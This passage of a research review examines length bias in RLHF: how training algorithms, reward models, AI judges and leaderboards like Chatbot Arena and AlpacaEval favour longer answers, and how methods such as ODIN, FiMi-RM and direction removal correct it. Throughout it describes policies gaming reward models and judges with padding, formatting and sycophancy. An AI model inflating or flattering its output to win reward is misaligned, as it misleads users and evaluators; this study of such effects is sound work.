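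All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues list divide by response length, as GRPO does, although PPO's formula does not. This flaw in the code may therefore have caused some of the length growth in PPO experiments. But if Singhal and colleagues' code had the same flaw, it cannot be enough to cause growth by itself, because their model's responses did not get longer when the reward favored short refusals.

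The drawback of removing the division is that long responses then contribute more to each update. Ding and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026), argue that no method based on outcome rewards can be both unbiased and unaffected by length.

### Growth without the normalization

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used the Dr. GRPO loss, so neither division can explain the growth it observed. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems several times, changing only the reward. One reward was an answer check. Another came from a 27-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. A simpler judge took this probability from the same base model's next-token predictions. A control run used random rewards. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

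| Reward | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 837 | 72.2% |
| Random | 863 | 72.8% |
| Simpler judge | 856 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 1,056 | 76.8% |
| Answer check | 1,049 | 76.9% |

Responses grew by about the same amount under the calibrated judge as under the answer check, which cannot reward long answers for their style. This is good evidence that the judge was not rewarding length itself.

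The reward must have risen as length grew, although the study states that it did not. Accuracy on the training problems rose, and the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below that accuracy throughout. The relevant sign of exploitation would be a rise in reward relative to accuracy, and that did not occur.

Most of the improvement did not need longer responses. The policy trained with the simpler judge gained 3.35 points with responses only 19 tokens longer, while the policy trained with the calibrated judge gained 4.65 points with responses 219 tokens longer. The 1.3-point difference is within the noise, and the study trained each policy only once. The token limit may hide some of the benefit of length, since it cut off 9.7% of the calibrated-judge policy's responses, up from 4.3% before training.

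### Tests for three sources of length

These experiments suggest that responses can grow because the reward favors length, because of the training algorithm, or because extra work improves the answers. An answer check also rewards useful reasoning, since that reasoning makes correct answers more likely. A reward favors length itself only if longer responses score higher than shorter ones of the same quality.

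Testing whether a reward favors length therefore requires holding quality fixed. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) did this for a continuous score on mathematics problems. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those at the token limit, but accuracy fell about as steeply, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the trend reflected correctness. Among responses to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, score and length still had a correlation of −0.43, so this reward favored shorter responses.

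The study then removed more and more of the reward's dependence on length. Without the correction, responses became 35% shorter during training. With increasingly strong corrections, they became 4% shorter, 13% longer and 34% longer. Only the reward differed between these runs, so the results show that it controlled the direction of the drift and that a correction can overshoot.

Changing the update while keeping the reward fixed, as in the comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, tests whether the algorithm itself makes responses longer. Training on random rewards is a weaker test because a response that has gone wrong gets the same expected advantage as one on the right track, so the effect of dividing by length averages out.

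The way to test whether extra length improves answers is to limit length and see whether quality falls, as in the chat experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*.

For PRBench, one could score padded copies of the same answers, repeat a run without the division by length, and ask lawyers and financial experts to compare answers of 2,000 and 4,900 tokens without a rubric. The last test matters most to users and is the only one that requires new human judgments.

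## Leaderboards and judges that also prefer length

Developers usually check whether training has improved a model or only made it wordier by asking people or another language model to compare its answers with an older model's. These evaluators tend to prefer longer answers too, so a wordier model can look better on every measure the developers have. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions in normal, concise and detailed styles. Ten common reward models, GPT-4 as a judge and 25 human raters all ranked the detailed answers first and the concise ones last, which could reflect a shared bias.

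Evaluators that favor length can lengthen a model's answers even if the reward has no length bias. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest win rate, it will tend to be one that writes longer answers. Wang and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other and often end up with the same blind spots.

### Human voters

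Much of the evidence on whether people prefer longer answers comes from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard built into a chat application. When two responses there differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of comparisons and the shorter one won 20%. The other 13% or so must have been ties, so the longer response won about three-quarters of the comparisons that had a winner.

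These raw figures mix the effect of length with the strength of the models, since stronger models may also write more. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, estimated the effects of length and model strength together. Between equally strong models, an answer that was relatively longer by one standard deviation won about 56% of the time.

Users of Scale AI's application also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate the wait with more careful thought, although an unmeasured difference between the models could also explain the preference.

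### AI judges

An early study, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model wrote to three creative writing prompts. When the lengths differed a lot, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The study also compared GPT-4's choices with people's on the HH dialogues. It measured bias as the judge's error rate when people chose the shorter answer minus its error rate when they chose the longer one. The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

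This measure overstates the difference between judges and people. Suppose both choose the longer answer in 62% of pairs and disagree on 30% of pairs. The disagreements then split evenly, 15% of all pairs in each direction. The judge disagrees with people on 39% of the pairs in which they chose the shorter answer (15/38) and on 24% of the pairs in which they chose the longer one (15/62), so the measure gives 0.15 even though the two favor length equally. GPT-4's value is about twice that, so GPT-4 probably did favor length more than these annotators.

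Newer judges vary widely. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared a tie. Other pairs had the same content with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

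| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can reach 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be chance. All five judges could recognize useful length, choosing the complete answer 88 to 100% of the time when the shorter answer was a cut-off version of it.

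AI judges may now differ from people more on formatting than on length. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people and GPT-4 had similar preferences for length. People preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its normal ones 62% of the time, and GPT-4 as a judge did so 66% of the time. People preferred the concise answers to the normal ones 11% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 16% of the time.

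Agreement with people is still a weak test of quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

### When length carries information

Hu and colleagues make the strongest case that part of the preference for length is legitimate. They model a judge's view of an answer's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness and consistency, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

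They tested this by changing one part at a time. GPT-4 preferred an original answer to the same answer repeated three times, which was longer but contained no new information. Answers that were illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details also won much less often than normal answers with similar entropy. Asking for more detail raised both the entropy and the win rate. GPT-4 was therefore not rewarding length by itself, though weaker judges sometimes did. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test in which repeating list items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10%.

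However, entropy does not measure whether information is true or useful. A paragraph of unneeded history can have as much entropy as one that answers the question. The theory is also hard to refute, because desirability is measured only by the judge's own verdicts. GPT-4's answers of 800 to 1,000 words had more entropy than its answers of 600 to 800 words but won less often. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, but the same explanation could be given for any such failure.

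If longer answers win partly because they contain more, subtracting the whole effect of length also subtracts some quality. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They had GPT-4 write five sets of references, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and called the resulting benchmark AdapAlpaca.

They used it to test how much of the improvement from DPO depends on length. DPO lengthened the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model's answers from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate by 8.3 points against the usual references and 7.0 points against references of similar length. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. In log-odds, a better scale than points for comparing win rates near zero, 67% of the larger model's gain and 53% of the smaller model's remained against references of similar length.

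The matching is coarse, though. A 267-word answer is compared with references that average 355 words, while an answer just under 200 words is compared with references that average 146. This favors the model with shorter answers, so DPO's real gain at equal length may be larger.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers, which it also wrote, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Its designers originally did not control for length because people in their data had shown preferences similar to the judge's. But *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not work on people.

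They correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer are

$$\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so that each additional increase in length matters less. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

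Suppose a model's term is −0.4, its length coefficient is 1, and the instruction term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.36 and the model wins 59% of the time. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.4 and it wins 40% of the time.

The regression can estimate the length coefficient only if the difference in length between a model's answers and the baseline's varies across instructions. If the difference were always the same, the data could not separate the length term from the model term, and the model's adjusted score might still include much of the benefit of its extra length.

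Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or verbose. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved an older GPT-4 with short answers up 20 places in the rankings, and moved a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, down eight.

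The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, probably favored long answers more than Arena voters did. The Arena ranking was not corrected for length, so if the two preferences had been equally strong, removing the judge's should have made the rankings less similar.

### What the correction misses

Two experiments by Hu and colleagues show the limits of this correction. In the first, they told GPT-4 Turbo how many words to write. The baseline answers, from the same model, averaged 364 words.

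| Requested words | Average words | Win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

One model's controlled win rate varied by 18 points depending on the requested length. Up to 800 words, the increase could come from leftover length bias or from better answers. Above 800 words, the ordinary win rate dropped by only 4 points, but the controlled rate dropped by 18. These answers were almost always much longer than the baseline's, so the regression extrapolated to equal lengths from data with hardly any equal-length pairs.

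In the second experiment, people compared three kinds of GPT-4 answers with the baseline and with references of similar length. One kind came from a "quality enhancement" prompt, which asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers.

| Win rate | People, usual baseline | GPT-4, usual baseline | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
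| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues criticize the controlled win rate for differing from people's verdicts against the usual baseline. This test is unfair because those verdicts include the length effect that the controlled rate is supposed to remove. The last column is a better comparison. The controlled rate is close to it for detailed answers, 6 points too high for concise ones, and almost 10 points too low for quality enhancement. It also ranks the quality-enhanced answers below the detailed ones, while people ranked them higher even at similar lengths.

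A model's developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the shortened answers' losses to their length and predicted a much higher win rate at equal length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

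### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, with one strength coefficient per model. LMSYS added four style features to this regression: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For length, the feature is

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

scaled so that its coefficient can be compared with the others. A difference of 20 tokens therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

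Length had the largest coefficient in the regression, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Similarly, some of the measured effect of length may be due to features that are more common in longer answers but missing from the regression.

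The table shows how controlling for these features changed the ranks of four models in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Unlike AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, the Arena uses the same one for all models. A model that writes useful explanations therefore loses as much credit as one that adds the same amount of padding. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and notes that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

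The Arena team later added tone and emoji to the regression. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reported that length still had the largest coefficient, 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone. The number of emoji had almost no effect.

Scale AI's leaderboard, launched in September 2025, controls for length, formatting and loading time in its main ranking. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th place and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th. Scale AI notes that both models often write long responses.

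### Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick

A model's leaderboard position can depend on which version its developer submits. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its April 5 announcement of the Llama 4 models, Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Maverick. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it released for download.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second in the Arena, and fifth with style control. The released version later entered in 32nd place, although score differences between models were often small.

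The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They also announced policy changes. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized models and Meta had correctly labeled its entry as experimental.

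The Decoder infers that Meta tuned the model for the benchmark, because the published comparisons contain longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoji. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, partly supported this inference in a podcast interview. In an excerpt posted by Willison, Zuckerberg said that the released version had "no tuning for that at all", which implies that the other version was tuned for it.

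Meta has not disclosed whether it rewarded length directly. It described supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO for the released Maverick, but did not explain how it trained the experimental version. The long answers could also have been a side effect of training on ordinary human preferences or on examples written in that style.

The ranks also do not measure how much of the experimental version's advantage came from length. Style control lowered that version by only three places, but this control adjusts for length and formatting together and may miss part of their effect. A better test would compare the two versions' answers to the same prompts at similar lengths, with voters who check the facts.

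## Reward models changed to stop paying for length

Developers who want shorter answers can change the reward model so that it rewards length less, whereas adjusting a leaderboard for length does not change how models are trained. The comparison data rarely show how much of the annotators' preference for longer answers was due to the extra content rather than the length itself, so every method for correcting the reward model has to make an assumption about this.

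### Separate scores for quality and length

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the reward model two output layers, called heads, which read the same internal representation of a response. One head produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda_1\big(|\rho(r_Q, |y|)| - \rho(r_L, |y|)\big) + \lambda_2\,|w_Q \cdot w_L|$$

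Here $r = r_Q + r_L$, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training responses, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two heads. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the sum of the two scores to predict the annotators' choices. The second part pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's correlation with length toward one. The third part keeps the heads from relying on the same part of the representation. After training, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

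ODIN assumes that quality does not correlate with length. If annotators value complete answers and complete answers are longer, the second part of the loss moves some of the reward for completeness into the head that the developers discard.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN's policies scored higher than ordinary PPO policies at the same response length. Others who re-ran the method found less benefit:

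- Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used it with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 71.4% under best-of-8, but only from 58.6% to 58.9% under DPO.
- Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, found a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% after PPO with ODIN, against 19.0% with an ordinary reward model. The SFT model reached 17.0%, so the ODIN run may simply have failed.
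- Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy and lost 31%. Its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261), so this was not a comparison at equal length.

An older method of the same kind has better evidence. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a small second model to absorb the preference for length and discarded it before PPO. Lamparth and colleagues report that people preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Its answers were shorter in all six configurations tested.

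### Prompts that call for a long answer

Bu and colleagues looked separately at prompts for which annotators favored the longer response. On these prompts, ODIN and data balancing (which Singhal and colleagues had tried on their three datasets) each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. Both also lowered its overall accuracy.

Their own method keeps the length head and adds a component that reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

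$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

The weight $w(x)$ should be small for a question about the capital of Peru and larger for a request to explain a tax return in detail. This assumes that the prompt shows how long an answer people want. Even when it does, the weight is the same for a detailed explanation and a padded one.

They then trained policies with PPO, starting from an SFT model whose answers averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

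| Reward model | Mean tokens | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 228 | 37% | 28% |

Balancing overcorrected, since its policy produced much shorter answers than the SFT model. GPT-4o may be biased toward longer answers, which could explain some of that policy's losses. That bias would not explain why the prompt-dependent weight succeeded, because its policy beat one that produced longer answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

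### Subtracting the length trend

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards:

1. Score a large set of responses to many prompts.
2. For each length, estimate the typical score of responses of about that length by fitting a line to the nearest ones. The estimates together form a curve $m(\ell)$.
3. Subtract the curve from each score, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\, m(|y|)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction.

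Suppose a 300-token answer scores 2.0 and a 150-token answer to the same prompt scores 1.7. If responses of these lengths typically score 1.5 and 0.9, the corrected scores at $\gamma = 1$ are 0.5 and 0.8, so the shorter answer ranks higher. At $\gamma = 0.5$, both corrected scores are 1.25.

The method treats the whole trend as bias, which is right only if long and short responses are equally good on average. Lamparth and colleagues summarize the original results, which were all favorable. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Using the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. RewardBench accuracy peaked near $\gamma = 1.4$, which removes more than the whole trend and so makes longer responses score lower on average.

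Zhao and colleagues build a similar correction into training, in a method called FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict that model's scores from response length alone. The last stage alternates between training the two, eight steps at a time. The small network is refitted to the trend between length and score, and the reward model learns to predict annotators' choices while reducing the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The small network can learn a curve of almost any shape, so the method does not assume a fixed reward per token.

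Reward rose almost linearly with answer length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore subtract too much from the longest answers or too little from the short ones. The training data were the HH dialogues, whose answers average about 80 tokens, so there were fewer examples in the range where reward flattened.

FiMi-RM made the reward model's accuracy depend much less on which answer was longer:

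| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

With labels from the corrected Qwen reward model, DPO produced answers of 174 tokens instead of 254. The win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, so most of the 80 extra tokens were probably unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

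### New training pairs

Another way to separate length from content is to create comparisons in which only one changes. Kim and colleagues took 50,000 pairs in which annotators had preferred the clearly longer response. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote versions of a response with the same meaning but a different length, and versions with the same length but different content.

To test for length bias, the researchers took pairs in which a reward model scored a long response A above a shorter response B, then cut A to B's length. If the model now scored B higher, length had decided the original choice. By this test, 47% of the pairs were length-biased. The researchers then trained the reward model on about 412,000 new pairs of two types, one in which B is labeled better than the shortened A, and one in which A is labeled better than a version of itself with the same length but worse content.

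The method depends on shortening a response without losing anything that made it better. A classifier checked that each shortened response kept its meaning, but a rewrite can do that and still drop a useful example. The label on the first type of pair also comes from a change in a reward model's ranking. Annotators had preferred the full version of A, but no person compared the shortened version with B.

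After PPO with the retrained reward model, answers were 45% shorter than with the original one. The ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and the length-controlled rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. It is unclear why the policy improved, because the retrained reward model did little better than guessing. It scored 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and 27.6% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which shows that it stopped favoring longer answers but not that it learned to recognize better ones.

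Cai and colleagues (2026) instead compare the same response under two versions of a prompt, one with an added length requirement. The reward model can then learn that a response's length matters when someone has asked for a particular length. Lamparth and colleagues report that this improved PPO policies over the baseline.

Changing the data can also affect refusals, since these are usually short. In *CROME*, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on additional pairs built around features that a language model had identified as causes of quality. When this model selected among sampled responses, refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common than with the ordinary reward model. Patterning, a method that reweights training pairs to improve results on a style-bias benchmark, had a much larger side effect. Accuracy on one group of safety prompts fell by 44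 points because the method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

### Editing the reward model's internal representations

A reward model usually turns a response into a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers, and its last layer computes the score as $r = w \cdot h + b$. If one direction in this space represents length, removing it does not require retraining the model.

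Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, find the direction with pairs of correct answers to the same mathematics problems, one concise and one verbose. They subtract the average vector of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones and scale the result to length one. Removing this direction $p$ changes the score to

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

Suppose $w \cdot p$ is 0.5, and $p \cdot h$ is 2.0 for a long answer and 0.4 for a short one. The long answer's score falls by 1.0 and the short one's by 0.2. If $w \cdot p$ is negative, the same formula raises the long answer's score, so it can also correct a bias against length. The central assumption is that this direction represents length and little else. Verbose rewrites may differ from concise answers in other ways, such as how fully they explain each step, and the edit would also remove the reward for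 those differences.

Fein and colleagues tested how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was verbose (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, and much better when it was verbose. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced both kinds of error, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

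The length penalty was too large because it let a wrong answer beat a 477-word solution to a school problem. A lower score alone would not be a fault, since readers may well dislike a solution that long.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change the last layer's weights instead:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and the same direction, this gives the same scores as the previous method. This method differs in how it chooses the direction $C$, the strength $\lambda$ and the attributes to correct. It first trains an encoder in which particular outputs track length, confidence, sycophancy and other named attributes. $C$ is the covariance between the reward model's vectors and one of these outputs. The strength is the setting that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset,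 the method picks the attributes that influence the scores most, which requires responses but no preference labels.

The choice of direction mattered a great deal. The method trains the encoder together with a decoder, which reconstructs differences between the reward model's vectors. Using the decoder's direction for each attribute raised accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.2 points for the covariance. When the method combined several edits, average accuracy on this benchmark rose from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models. In these pairs, the worse response has the more attractive length or formatting. A reward model whose bias had reversed could also do well on them, so the effect on trained policies is more informative:

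| Policy and reward model | Words | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before GRPO | 274 | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before GRPO | 301 | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

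The edits removed most or all of the growth in length without lowering quality. Liu and colleagues also measured sycophancy, which work on length usually ignores. Sycophancy fell too, but it is one of the attributes the method can correct. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, did not rate expressed confidence. Both policies were trained against the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, which had gained the most from editing on two of the three benchmarks.

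*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which, unlike most of the methods above, doesn't require anyone to name length as a problem. CausalRM splits the reward model's vector into two parts and computes the reward from the first alone. A separate predictor estimates annotators' choices from the second part, and training changes that part to make the predictor fail. This should leave everything that matters for the reward in the first part and irrelevant attributes, such as length, in the second.

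In theory, this could go wrong when longer responses win more often, because length then helps predict the annotators' choices and training could keep it in the first part and remove it from the second. One experiment suggests that the method can still avoid relying on such a shortcut. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test pairs where the phrase didn't help predict the preferred response, CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower.

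Yang and colleagues plotted the average reward for preferred mathematics solutions of different lengths. CausalRM's rewards hardly varied with length, while the other reward models gave clearly higher rewards to shorter solutions. The averages combine different problems, so part of the other models' trend could reflect difficulty, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

### A re-test with 64 responses per prompt

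Lamparth and colleagues tested whether two of these corrections still work when a reward model chooses among many responses to the same prompt. They compared the subtraction method of Huang and colleagues with the direction removal of Fein and colleagues. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each of the five reward models from the correlation measurements described earlier picked the response it scored highest. The prompts were 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, none of which the researchers had used to fit the corrections.

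On AlpacaEval, the subtraction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when pooled over all prompts, but increased it from 0.103 to 0.116 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters when choosing among responses to one prompt, and direction removal reduced it to 0.035. The table's win rates are length-controlled and compare the responses chosen with and without the correction, so 50% means no change.

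| AlpacaEval | Correlation: original | Direction removed | Trend subtracted | Win rate: direction removed | Trend subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

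Subtracting the trend gave three of the reward models a bias against length that they had not had before. On the mathematics problems it did the reverse, giving the four newer reward models a stronger preference for longer answers than any of them had originally:

| GSM8K | Correlation: original | Direction removed | Trend subtracted | Accuracy: original | Direction removed | Trend subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
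| DeBERTa | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

### How the pooled correlation can vanish while the other grows

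A correlation pooled across prompts mixes differences between responses to one prompt with differences between prompts. For example, a reward model might ignore length when it compares responses to the same prompt, but give higher scores to all responses to a complex question. A straight line fitted to the four scores below rises by 0.008 per token. The last column shows each score after subtracting 0.008 for every token in the response.

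| Response | Tokens | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question, short answer | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Simple question, long answer | 150 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Complex question, short answer | 250 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Complex question, long answer | 350 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The pooled correlation between length and corrected score is exactly zero. But for both questions, the long answer now scores 0.8 less than the short one, so the correction has created a bias against length in a reward model that had no length bias.

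This probably happened on AlpacaEval, where responses to some prompts are both longer and higher-scoring. On GSM8K, the subtraction raised the within-prompt correlation of the newer reward models, so the trend it removed must have sloped downward. Hard problems could cause such a slope, since their solutions tend to be longer and are more often wrong. Subtracting a downward trend rewards the policy for writing more.

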